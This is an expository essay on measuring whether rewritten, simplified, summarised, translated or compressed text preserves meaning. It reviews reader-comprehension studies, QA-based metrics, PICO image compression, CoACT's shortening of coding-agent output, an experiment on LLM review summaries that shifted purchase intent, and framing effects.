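Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, chose 112 native English speakers as readers, although simplified texts are often meant for people learning English. With native speakers, a wrong answer would more likely reflect a fault in the text than trouble with the language.

The texts were the first two paragraphs of 30 *Guardian* articles that an English-teaching site had adapted at several levels of difficulty. Each of the 60 paragraphs had three multiple-choice questions from an existing collection, 180 in all. For each question, one wrong option reflected a plausible misreading of the relevant lines, and the others reflected less careful reading. Agrawal and Carpuat added a fifth option for cases where the paragraph didn't support the question or any of the answers.

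Each participant saw six passages, all in the same version. The eleven versions were the original, a simplification by human editors, and the output of nine automatic systems. Some systems were trained on pairs of difficult and simple texts, and two of those appear twice because they can aim at different American school grades. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was simply asked to make the text easy for a non-native speaker. KIS ("Keep it Simple") was trained by trial and error, with rewards for simple, fluent and accurate text.

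The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind. The last column is what remains after subtracting the four ordinary options.

| Version | Correct | Plausible misreading | "Unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Human simplification | 77.2 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| MUSS, trained on paired texts | 76.1 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| ControlT5 | 74.4 | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| ChatGPT | 74.4 | 9.4 | 15.0 |
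| MUSS, without paired texts | 73.3 | 6.7 | 16.1 |
| ControlSup, grade 7 | 70.6 | 3.9 | 20.0 |
| EditCL, grade 7 | 69.4 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| EditCL, grade 5 | 69.4 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| ControlSup, grade 5 | 67.8 | 11.1 | 17.2 |
| KIS | 20.5 | 7.2 | 64.4 |

The paper's headline finding is that readers marked at least 14% of the questions unanswerable even with the best system, but they did the same for 12% to 14% of questions with the human-written texts. The original contains the answer to every question, so its 12% must come mostly from readers who missed an inference or preferred not to guess. The best system had only three more questions out of 180 marked unanswerable than the original did.

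Agrawal and Carpuat reply that the gap remains when they keep only the questions that people could answer from both human-written versions. The systems made between 8% and 47% of those questions unanswerable. But only one person answered each question for each version, and a second reader of the original would presumably have called some of those questions unanswerable too. When the researchers collected a second set of answers for six passages, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The 8% is therefore probably an overestimate of what the best system lost. The failure of KIS is far too large to be explained by disagreement between readers.

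They also conclude that people understood the best systems' output as well as human-written text. The data would not yet pass an equivalence test. MUSS scores 2.2 points below the original, and if the 180 answers for each version are treated as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 5 points above the original to about 9.5 points below it. The answers aren't independent, since ten readers were enough to cover all 60 passages in one version. The study is large enough to rank the systems roughly and to detect a severe loss of comprehension, but not to show that a rewrite is within 5 points of its original.

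The column of plausible misreadings is useful because it separates readers who know that something is missing from readers who have come away with a false belief. ChatGPT and ControlT5 have the same share of correct answers, but ChatGPT's readers chose the plausible misreading on 17 questions, against 11 for ControlT5. A patient who can't find the dose in a leaflet may phone the hospital, while one who has misread it probably won't. (Six questions are too few to say that ChatGPT was really worse.)

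Agrawal and Carpuat then checked which automatic scores would have ranked the systems in the same order as readers' accuracy did. With KIS left out as an outlier, the rank correlation between readers' accuracy and a widely used embedding score of similarity to the original was −0.38, so systems that stayed closer to the original by this measure tended to do slightly worse. Eight systems are too few to read much into the minus sign, but there is no hint that the score tracks understanding. A score called SARI did much better, at 0.78. However, it also compares the output with a human simplification, and people who already have one seldom need a machine to write another. *Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts* (Asthana, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) tested a different task, rewriting definitions for people who don't know one of the terms. The automatic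 scores there also correlated only weakly, at about 0.1 to 0.3, with people's ratings of comprehension and of whether the meaning had survived.

Replacing the readers with a model worked better. UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions in several formats, took the same multiple-choice test. Its ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.84, or 0.74 without KIS. It could not reliably separate systems that were close together, which is often the comparison a buyer wants. It also did better on the human simplification than on the original, though people did about equally well on both. A metric that used automatically generated questions and answers reached a correlation of 0.40 at best, so the human-written questions evidently mattered a lot.

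### Letting a model write the questions

Human-written questions are expensive, and each new text needs its own, so several recent systems use language models both to write the questions and to answer them. Unlike a person, a model keeps no memory between runs, so it can read each version without remembering the other, and its answers can be compared directly without splitting readers into groups. However, a model may not answer as people would.

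*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) is a method for helping an English speaker decide whether to send out a French translation that she can't read. A model lists the facts in the English sentence and turns them into questions, about three per sentence. Another system translates the French back into English. The model then answers each question twice, once from the original sentence and once from the back-translation, and the score is the average overlap between the two answers.

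When Ki and colleagues planted errors in translations of Covid-19 information, the overlap score fell as it should, averaging 0.82 after spelling mistakes and 0.50 after changes to the meaning of a word or phrase. Naturally occurring errors in biomedical translations were harder to spot. Translations with a critical error averaged 0.69, and those with nothing worse than a "neutral" remark from professional translators averaged 0.74. Even good translations score well below 1 because the same answer can be worded differently, so users have to learn from experience what score is normal. In a simulation without actual English speakers, AskQE's decisions to accept or reject each translation matched the professionals' 75.8% of the time, against 68.9% for the best competing method.

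Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, applied the idea to whole paragraphs of fiction. They call their method TREQA and define its score as an average over all the questions one might ask about the original. With $O$ for the original and $R$ for the new version, as before,

$$M(R,O) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_O}\Big[\rho\big(\mathrm{QA}(R,q),\,\mathrm{QA}(O,q)\big)\Big].$$

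Here $\pi_O$ is a distribution over questions about the original, $\mathrm{QA}(R,q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ after reading $R$, and $\rho$ scores how well two answers agree. This measure is nearly the belief version with one model reader, except that it compares written answers instead of credences.

The model samples only a few questions, and Fernandes and colleagues warn that the number needed to catch every possible mistranslation can be unmanageably large. They therefore also tried showing the model the candidate translations before it wrote its questions, so that it could ask about the differences. They then tested how often the method predicted which of two translations experts preferred. With GPT-4o and a human translation for reference, seeing the candidates raised accuracy from 59.4% to 65.0%, compared with 62.2% for COMET, an established metric, and 50% for guessing.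 With Sonnet 3.5, it lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 58.3%. On a second set of novels, where one translation was by Google and the other by a person, TREQA often did worse than guessing.

These numbers are unimpressive, but expert preference may be the wrong target. Experts can prefer a translation for its rhythm or dialogue, which a test of content should ignore.

Showing the candidate translations to the model writing the questions also biased its answers. The model was supposed to take the correct answers from the reference text, but it often copied them from whichever translation came first. Accuracy rose sharply when the better translation came first and fell below chance when the worse one did. Fernandes and colleagues mostly fixed this by discarding those answers and having the model answer the questions again from the reference.

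Seeing the rewrite before writing the questions helps an honest tester find the damage, but it would equally help a dishonest one avoid asking about it. In *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026), a system reads the source once, before any summary exists, and produces a list of questions, each marked as main or supporting. Every summary is then tested on the same list.

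Fahimi and colleagues used fixed questions because general ratings had stopped being informative. When they asked a model to rate how free summaries of research papers, government reports and patents were from invented content, all five summarisers averaged at least 9.97 out of 10. On a set of contracts, eight summarisers got almost the same general ratings, but their scores on the fixed questions ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. This wider spread doesn't prove that the questions rank the summarisers correctly, and Fahimi and colleagues have not yet compared the ranking with what people prefer.

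Their question score can't be reused unchanged for rewrites, either. It multiplies the share of main questions that the summary answers by the share of supporting questions that it does not answer, because a summary should leave details out. A perfect rewrite would answer every question and so score zero, as would the original.

### What a list of questions misses

For the engineer's note, AskQE might generate the questions "What may be leaking?" and "When should someone check it?" Both the original and the blunt rewrite give the answers "the new pump" and "before Friday's run". The blunt rewrite gets full marks because the first question already contains the hedge "may", so the answers don't test whether the rewrite kept it. Ki and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: their system has difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". They class such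 changes as minor, which is reasonable for a translated Covid-19 notice, but a request to sound more confident or more polite is likely to produce changes of this kind.

Human-written questions can have the same fault. In an example from Agrawal and Carpuat, the original says a roboticist is working on "a program that proposes using drones to inspect infrastructure". The simplified version changes this proposal into a plan, in which the program "will use drones" to check telephone lines and bridges. One of the three questions is what the program will enable drones to do, and readers of both versions would pick the option about examining bridges and telephone lines. The simplification also drops pipelines from the list of things to inspect, and no question mentions them.

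A tester who knows about this weakness can add hedges to the list. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes questions on whether a summary presents uncertain information from the source as certain and whether it reports something planned as already done. The first question would catch the change in the drone example. That checklist is for a model comparing two texts, but a test with readers can check for the same errors by asking, "How likely is it that this will happen?"

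Additions are harder to detect, because questions drawn from the original cover only what the original says. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, appended up to five sentences from unrelated papers to summaries of scientific papers. A good metric's score should fall a little further with each added sentence. SummaQA, which scores a summary by how well a model can use it to answer questions about the source, showed no usable trend. Word-overlap scores fell every time, though they are very poor at spotting a reversed meaning. SummaQA was, however, one of the few metrics that stayed steady when a model made a summary longer or shorter without changing its content.

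The solution is to draw questions from the rewrite as well. In the case of the climate post, where a model added made-up "new research", one question would ask what the research found. Only readers of the rewrite could answer it. This doubles the work, and some of the questions can't be written until the rewrite exists.

People also don't think to ask about what seems obvious. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, criticised tests of machine reading on these grounds and called the resulting questions "scattershot". They recommend deciding what a reader should understand from a given type of text before writing any questions. For stories, they suggest asking where everything is, what happens in what order, what causes each event, and why the characters act as they do. A tester who followed this template would have asked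 why the treasurer resigned, and so would have noticed how "one day before the annual audit began" affects readers. But they call the template a lower bound on understanding. It doesn't cover a story's message, for instance.

Asking about a belief can also create it. A reader of the original announcement may never have wondered about the treasurer's motives until the test brought them up. If readers of both versions then become suspicious, their answers won't show a difference that existed before the question was asked. Having readers retell the text in their own words before they see any questions, as Bible translators do, probably helps, although someone then has to score the retellings.

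Drawing questions at random from a large pool makes the result harder to rig and allows a limited guarantee. If a rewrite changes the answers to 5% of the pool, twenty random questions will miss every change 36% of the time, and sixty will miss them all about 5% of the time. The guarantee covers only what is in the pool, and it is weak for rare but serious errors. If the only change to a medical leaflet is a wrong dose, and one question in a thousand asks about the dose, sixty random questions will miss it 94% of the time. Questions like that have to be included every time. Even a complete list of questions would measure only what readers believe, and readers can reach the same credence for very different reasons.

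## The same actions, defined and measured

The action version of the reader-response test compares the two groups' choices instead of their beliefs. This suits a hospital that mainly wants patients to come back when they notice a danger sign.

### The definition

Let $p(a \mid T)$ be the share of readers who choose action $a$ after reading text $T$. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a rewrite $R$ of an original $O$ passes if

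$$A(O,R) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\,p(a \mid O) - p(a \mid R)\,\big| \le \varepsilon .$$

$A$ is the smallest share of readers who would have to choose differently for one group's choices to match the other's. Suppose readers of the engineer's note can ignore the pump, check it or order a new one. After the original, 10% ignore it, 80% check it and 10% order a new one. After the blunt rewrite, nobody ignores it, 40% check it and 60% order a new one. With these invented figures, $A$ is 0.5, so the blunt rewrite fails at any sensible tolerance.

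The action version has some practical advantages. Readers don't have to put a number on their beliefs, and the tester doesn't plant a suspicion by asking about it. Hospitals and shops also already record many choices. But one choice gives the tester less information about a reader than a credence does. For a choice that half the readers make, the standard deviation is 50 points instead of the 25 assumed earlier for credences, so an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points needs about 1,700 readers per version instead of 430.

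Changes in opposite directions can cancel out here too, so $A$ gives only a minimum for the share of readers whose choice the rewrite would change.

Researchers on automatic summarisation ran tests of this kind in the 1990s. In SUMMAC, a 1998 US government evaluation, people judged whether documents were relevant to a given topic, using either the full text or a machine-generated summary. They worked nearly twice as fast with summaries, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. However, relevance is easy to judge. A reader can tell that an article is about oil spills even if the summary gets the ship, the date and the cause wrong.

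### Training a compressor on people's choices

*Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021) uses people's decisions to train a system, whereas SUMMAC used them to judge finished ones. Its method, PICO, compresses images so heavily that they no longer look like the originals, but is trained to keep people acting as they would if they had seen the originals.

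Let $x$ be an original image, $p_O(a \mid x)$ the probability that a person takes action $a$ after seeing it, and $p_\theta(a \mid x)$ the probability after seeing a compressed version from a compressor with settings $\theta$. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Div}\big(p_O(a \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(a \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. This is the action version with a different distance, averaged over images. It is also a matching target, a training goal that rewards a new version for producing the same response as the original.

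Nobody can calculate this loss directly, because the two probabilities describe people, and the system records only their actions. PICO therefore estimates it from a randomised experiment. For each image, the system flips a coin to choose whether to show the person the original or a compressed version, then records the person's action.

Next, a neural network called the action discriminator receives the original image and the action, and predicts whether the person saw the original. It never receives the compressed image. With equally many cases of each kind, the best possible prediction is

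$$d(a,x) = \frac{p_O(a \mid x)}{p_O(a \mid x) + p_\theta(a \mid x)} .$$

Suppose 60% of people who see a photo of a car call it affordable, but only 40% of those who see the compressed version do. If someone answers "affordable", the probability that they saw the original is then 0.6, and if they answer "not affordable", it is 0.4. If compression didn't affect people's answers, the probability would always be 0.5, however different the two images looked, so differences that don't affect behaviour don't count.

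The action discriminator can't yet train the compressor, because its output doesn't show which compressed image would have led to a better action. So Reddy and colleagues used distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. They trained a second network, the image discriminator, to predict the action discriminator's output from the original and compressed images. It effectively learns the average score of the actions people take after seeing that compressed image. The system then adjusts the compressor's settings so that its images score higher, collects new actions, and repeats the cycle.

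Retraining the discriminators repeatedly matters because, if they stay fixed, the compressor can score higher by exaggerating the original's usual effect than by reproducing it. In the example, a compressed photo that 60% of people call affordable, just like the original, averages $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, while one that everyone calls affordable averages 0.6. Retraining corrects this. Once everyone calls the compressed photo affordable, that answer becomes evidence of compression, and its score drops to $0.6/1.6$, or about 0.38.

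In the experiments, though, Reddy and colleagues collected a single batch of responses to randomly compressed images and trained everything on it, so this correction never took place. That hardly matters for reading digits, where people agree on the answer, but it could matter for judgements on which they disagree, such as whether a car is affordable.

### What survived compression

A separate model, trained beforehand on images of the same kind, encodes each image as a list of features. The compressor only selects which features to transmit, and the system fills in the rest with random but plausible values. The table shows what the compressor kept in four kinds of task, two of which Reddy and colleagues ran with two different questions.

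| Images | What people had to decide | Kept | Randomised or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Which digit it was | The digit | Handwriting style |
| Faces | Whether the eyes were covered | Glasses | Hair colour and other facial details |
| Faces | Whether the head was covered | Hats | Eyes and other details |
| Cars | Whether the car was worth less than $20,000 | Overall shape and sportiness | Colour and background |
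| Cars | Whether the car was dark or light | Colour | Pose and apparent price |
| Racing game | How to steer | Nearby bends | Road farther ahead |

The two car tasks are the most interesting because they started from the same photos. A white sports car could come out as a red sports car when the image was compressed for people judging price, and as a white van when it was compressed for people judging colour. Each compressed image lets people answer its own question correctly but could badly mislead someone answering the other.

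On the first three kinds of image, PICO needed up to two to four times fewer bits than a method that transmitted randomly chosen features. Compared with JPEG at its lowest quality, PICO used far fewer bits, and people's actions matched those for the original images more often for faces, about as often for digits, and less often for cars. In the racing game, 12 players got about as far along the road with PICO as with uncompressed images, although the compressor had learned from only one other person's play.

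The training data partly explain why the compressor for car prices preserved sportiness. Reddy and colleagues labelled seven makes, including Ferrari and Porsche, as unaffordable, labelled wagons, minivans and vans as affordable, and discarded the other cars. They did not ask people about the original photos. For digits and faces they used the labels that came with the datasets, so the compressors learned from people's real responses to uncompressed images only in the colour survey and the racing game. When they evaluated the finished compressors on digits, faces and cars, they did compare people's answers about the original and compressed images.

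All of these experiments used images, not text, though Reddy and colleagues suggest that better generative models could extend the method to text. For the car price task, PICO often produces a realistic picture of a car that doesn't exist, with no sign that its colour is invented. If a system rewrote car adverts for people who only decide whether a price is plausible, the same kind of training could let it change "white" to "red". The advert would pass the action version, but a buyer who wanted a white car would have a false belief about its colour.

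### Keeping a coding agent's next action the same

*CoACT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the action version to text. The reader is a coding agent, a language model that works on a program by issuing commands and reading their output. This output can be long, and the agent processes it again at every later step. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, it made up 45.7% of the tokens (pieces of words) that an agent used. CoACT trains a small model to shorten each output so that the agent's next command stays the same.

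To make training examples, a larger model first writes eight shortened candidates for a printout. The agent then reads the full printout eight times, with some randomness, which gives eight acceptable next actions $a_1,\dots,a_8$. After each candidate $\hat{o}$, it produces only the action it considers most likely, $\hat{a}$. A function scores how similar two actions are, from 0 to 1, by comparing the type of command, the file, the search pattern and so on. The reward is the average of the three highest scores,

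$$r(\hat{o}) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k \in \text{top 3}} \mathrm{sim}(\hat{a}, a_k),$$

and a candidate survives if this is at least 0.6. From the survivors, CoACT takes up to four of the shortest as examples for the small model. If none survive, it uses the full printout, which teaches the small model to leave such printouts alone. Chen and colleagues then repeated the process with an agent that was already reading shortened printouts, since it would be doing so in practice.

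They tested the result on 200 bugs with three agents.

| Agent | Solved with full printouts | Solved with CoACT | Tokens per bug, full (millions) | Tokens per bug, CoACT (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.0% | 60.5% | 3.795 | 2.428 |
| Deepseek-v4-Pro | 76.5% | 75.0% | 1.068 | 0.868 |
| Gemini3-Flash | 73.5% | 77.5% | 0.685 | 0.422 |

Token use falls by 33% on average, with little or no drop in the number of bugs solved. The differences in success are three to eight bugs out of 200 and could easily be chance.

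In further tests with Qwen, the agent solved only 50.0% of the bugs when CoACT chose the shortest candidates without checking the next action. It solved 58.0% when CoACT picked among the candidates at random, with no reward, which is close to the 60.5% of the full method. The action reward seems to help mainly by limiting the harm done by the length reward.

Chen and colleagues justify the method by arguing that if every shortened printout leads to the same next action, the agent follows the same path as before and solves the same bugs. The argument is valid, but the agent evidently took a different path, since the average number of steps with Qwen fell from 92.6 to 77.5. As far as one can tell from 200 bugs, it did no worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full printouts contained distractions. Under a literal reading of the definition, this improvement counts as a failure, as it did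 with the simplified texts whose readers understood more.

The reward is also more lenient than the action version. Suppose that after the full printout the agent runs the tests three times out of eight and opens various files the other five times. A shortened printout after which it always runs the tests gets the maximum reward, because it matches three of the eight actions, even though $A$ is 0.625. This leniency makes sense for an agent that has several good ways to proceed. It would make less sense for patients. If three in eight phoned the hospital after reading the original leaflet, a rewrite that made all of them phone would still get the maximum reward.

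The similarity function adds another source of error. Human annotators judged whether the two actions in each of 100 pairs were the same, and with the threshold of 0.6, the function's results matched theirs on 80.0% of pairs. Mistakes are more serious when the function treats different actions as the same, because damaged printouts are then accepted. Treating equivalent actions as different only makes CoACT compress less than it could.

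A more important limit for rewriting is that the check stops after one action. Suppose a printout reports two failing tests and the agent starts by opening the file for the first. A shortened version that omits the second test leads to the same next action, so it passes. The agent might rerun the tests later and find the second failure, but a person reading a rewritten email usually can't recover what was left out. One result hints that such losses occur. When Chen and colleagues used Deepseek-v4-Pro instead of Gemini3-Flash to write the candidates, with the same filter, the Qwen agent solved 52.5% of the bugs instead of 60.5%. The gap is 16 bugs, so chance may explain some of it, but candidates that pass the same check can apparently differ in what else they lose.

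### From one choice to every choice

It is easy to see how a change in belief can escape a single choice. Suppose a used laptop costs £100 and is worth £200 to a buyer if the battery is sound, but nothing otherwise. The seller writes "the battery seems fine", and a rewrite says "the battery is fine". Readers of the original have a credence of 0.55 that the battery is sound, and readers of the rewrite 0.95. Their expected gains from buying are

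$$0.55 \times 200 - 100 = 10 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95 \times 200 - 100 = 90$$

pounds. Both groups buy, so $A$ is zero and the lost hedge goes unseen.

At a price of £150, the same calculation gives −£40 for readers of the original and +£40 for readers of the rewrite, so the first group refuses and the second buys. The two groups' beliefs already differed at the first price, but that price was too low for the difference to affect their decisions.

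A suitable price exists for any difference in belief. Suppose a reader's credence in some statement is $c_O$ after the original and $c_R$ after the rewrite, with $c_O < c_R$. Offer her a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, at a price $s$ between the two credences. Her expected gain from buying it after the original is

$$c_O(1-s) + (1-c_O)(-s) = c_O - s < 0,$$

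and after the rewrite it is $c_R - s > 0$. If she maximises her expected gain, she refuses the ticket after the original and buys it after the rewrite. If $c_O$ is the larger, she does the reverse. So if her choices match in every possible decision, including all decisions about such tickets, her credences must be equal. A rewrite that passes the action version for every decision therefore also passes the belief version for every question.

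The proof holds whether or not readers are indifferent to risk. A cautious reader who maximises expected utility will pay less for the ticket, but the credence at which she starts to accept still rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the price does, so some price still separates $c_O$ from $c_R$. The proof does assume that she values money the same way after both texts and that she chooses consistently, which real people often don't.

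The two measures are also related numerically. Draw the price $s$ at random between 0 and 1. A reader who maximises expected gain chooses differently after the two texts exactly when $s$ falls between her two credences, which has a probability of $|c_O - c_R|$. Averaging over readers and questions gives

$$\Pr(\text{choices differ}) = \mathbb{E}_{r,q}\,\big|\,c_r(q \mid O) - c_r(q \mid R)\,\big| = D(O,R),$$

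the distance from the belief version. For the engineer's note, where $D$ was 0.55 for the blunt rewrite and 0.05 for the chatty one, this means that readers of the blunt version would change their minds about 55% of randomly priced tickets on the leak. With the chatty version, they would do so for only 5%.

Real tests have to compare two groups. If the testers offer tickets at many prices, the share of each group that buys at price $s$ is the share with a credence above $s$. This gives them the full distribution of credences in each group, but doesn't show which reader would have had which credence. The union letter, which moved two factions by equal amounts in opposite directions, would pass the test at every price.

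Readers of the original and the rewrite can believe the same things and still make different choices. A rewrite can change what readers want without changing what they think is true, for instance by making a holiday sound more glamorous. People also sometimes choose differently when the same facts are worded in another way, an effect psychologists call framing.

A belief test with a tolerance can also pass a rewrite that changes every reader's choice. If the rewrite raises readers' credence that the battery is sound from 0.49 to 0.51, $D$ is only 0.02. But at a price of £100, all of them switch from not buying to buying, so $A$ is 1. By the original's estimate, each buyer loses only £2 on average, so a tester who weights each changed choice by the reader's expected loss would treat this case as minor.

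A ticket is useless if nobody can find out whether the statement was true, as with the treasurer's motives. Testers also can't test every decision, so they have to pick a few, much as they pick a question set for the belief version. One approach, based on the laptop example, is to vary the cost of acting. For the engineer's note, testers could ask readers whether they would replace the pump if a new one cost £100, £1,000 or £10,000. If both groups give the same answers at all three prices, the rewrite is less likely to have changed readers' estimate of the risk by much.

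### Shoppers who read a summary of a review

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios after reading either reviews or language models' summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original review. That gives an $A$ of about 0.32, far beyond any reasonable tolerance. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

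The abstract and the release both describe people as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

The experiment shows what happens when a summary reverses a review's verdict, so its result does not apply to summaries in general. The abstract doesn't mention how the reviews were chosen, but UC San Diego says the researchers picked examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. In a reply to a peer reviewer, Alessa and colleagues confirmed that the original reviews were neutral or negative and that the model had turned them positive. The press accounts that mention this selection, such as MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, are therefore right. The experiment did not measure how often summaries reverse a verdict.

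Alessa and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label originals and summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and counted how often the label changed. The published abstract gives 26.42%, which the release rounds to 26.5%. The first version, posted in July 2025 as *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives 21.86%. The difference comes entirely from Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which the researchers added after a reviewer asked about them. Summaries by these two models changed the label more often. The release also applies the figure to reviews, but the average includes summaries of news interviews. The figure for reviews alone is about 22%.

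Most of these changes differed from the kind participants saw. In the first version, only about 4% of the Amazon summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. With all four models, the most common change was from positive to neutral. By contrast, Quan concludes in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries of reviews systematically inflate sentiment. The direction may depend on the models and the reviews. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that they had used the 1,000 longest Amazon reviews, and long reviews probably contain more mixed opinions that a summary could make neutral.

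Some of the changes may also be errors by GPT-4o-mini, whose labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If its errors on an original and its summary were independent, the label would change in about 15% of pairs even if every summary were perfect. Three of the first four models had change rates between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews. The errors are presumably not independent, since both texts express the same opinion, so the rate of false changes is likely lower than 15%.

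A changed label doesn't always change a reader's decision. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary keeps the complaints and the return but shortens the praise, and the label changes from neutral to negative. Both texts tell a shopper that the customer returned the tablet because 8 GB was not enough, so the shopper may well make the same choice after reading either one.

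The effect on buying itself looks reliable for the chosen reviews. The reported chi-squared statistic of 78 implies roughly 650 to 700 answers, or nine or ten per person, assuming both versions received the same number. The 84% is therefore a share of answers, and MediaPost is slightly wrong to say that 84% of the people would buy. The chi-squared test also treats all the answers as independent, although answers from the same person are not. But the gap is large enough that it would probably still be significant if each person counted only once.

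It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the changed verdict. The study compared long originals with short summaries, so brevity and tidier prose may also have made participants more willing to buy the product. A third group reading summaries that kept the original verdict would separate these effects. Participants also only said what they would buy. Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a more demanding set-up with real purchases, a nine-month randomised experiment with review summaries on an Asian car-selling platform where the average car cost about $62,000.

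A shop that measured only its total sales could miss the problem. If 4% of summaries raise the purchase rate by 32 percentage points and the others have no effect, the average rises by about 1.3 points. Summaries that turn praise into indifference would lower it again, so total sales might barely change even though some customers bought headphones that the reviewer had warned against.

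## When two wordings state the same facts and readers respond differently

The summaries in the shopping experiment turned complaints into praise, so their content clearly changed. A rewrite that keeps every stated fact but still gets a different response is harder to judge. Readers react to tone, order and emphasis, which most people would call style. If a reader-response test counts all these reactions, it treats style as content, and a rewriting system that has to pass the test can change almost nothing.

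Someone who asks for a more polite version of an email wants it to annoy the recipient less than the original would. A rewrite that achieves this would fail a strict test that requires both versions to have the same effect on readers, even if they state the same facts.

### The disease problem

The best-known example of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as lives lost.

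| Version | Certain outcome | Gamble | Chose certainty | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die, so the two descriptions of the certain outcome entail each other, as do the two descriptions of the gamble. A rewrite that turned the first version into the second would therefore pass the two-way entailment check. But in the action version, $A$ would be 0.5, as bad as the invented result for the blunt pump note.

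Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by how people value gains and losses. Each additional life saved seems to matter a little less than the one before, so saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and certainty looks attractive. Additional deaths also lose some of their force, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better. They regarded the reversal as inconsistent, because a rational person's preference shouldn't depend on the description. If they are right, the rewrite is faithful and fails only because its readers make a mistake. (Using model readers wouldn't avoid the problem, since Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, found that reframing changed language models' decisions in 28.6% of cases on average.)

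### What a choice of wording gives away

*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) makes a good case that logical equivalence is the wrong standard for many framing effects. Two wordings must also be "information equivalent", meaning that listeners can infer nothing relevant to their decision from which one the speaker chose.

Shoppers rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The percentages are equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that an experimenter can't give participants a fact without putting it into words. Participants also learn which words the speaker chose, and that differs between the two labels.

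The choice of wording is informative because speakers choose differently in different circumstances. In a 2003 experiment that Leong (2017) describes, people called a cup half empty more often if it had been full before. According to *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, if two research teams have the same record, people are more likely to describe the one with the better reputation by its success rate. A listener who thinks better of a team after hearing its success rate is therefore making a sensible inference.

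The size of the inference follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a surgeon may or may not think an operation is safer than most, and a patient starts with a credence of 0.5 that she does. Surgeons who think so say "90% survive" 80% of the time and "10% die" the rest of the time. Other surgeons say "90% survive" only 40% of the time. (All these figures are invented.) The patient's credence that the surgeon thinks the operation is safer than most should then be

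$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.25,$$

depending on whether she said "90% survive" or "10% die".

Now suppose the surgeon writes "10% die" and asks a system for a friendlier tone, and the system changes it to "90% survive". Patients who think she chose those words end up at 0.67 instead of the 0.25 her own words would have produced, so they have a false impression of her opinion. Patients who know that the system always mentions survival should learn nothing from the wording and stay at 0.5. They haven't been misled, but they have lost evidence about what their surgeon thinks. Entailment checks miss both changes because the survival rate stays the same.

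People do seem to adjust in this way. Leong (2018) reports that when speakers and listeners had competing interests, speakers stopped choosing wordings as they normally would, and listeners stopped drawing the usual inferences. But readers of a polished email often don't know it was polished.

Word order can also imply something a sentence doesn't state. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" describes the two groups as equal but makes boys the standard of comparison. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a short report on a study that found no difference in achievement. Half read three sentences comparing girls with boys, and the rest read the same sentences with the groups swapped. Everyone then said which group they thought was naturally more skilled at maths.

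When asked what had influenced them most, 71% of participants pointed to at least one of these sentences. Of those participants, 51% chose boys when the report compared girls with boys, and 29% did when it compared boys with girls. Among the other participants, the figures were 77% and 35%. A rewriting system could easily swap the two nouns to improve the rhythm. Counting words would show no change, but measuring readers' beliefs would show a shift of 22 percentage points in the first group and 42 in the second.

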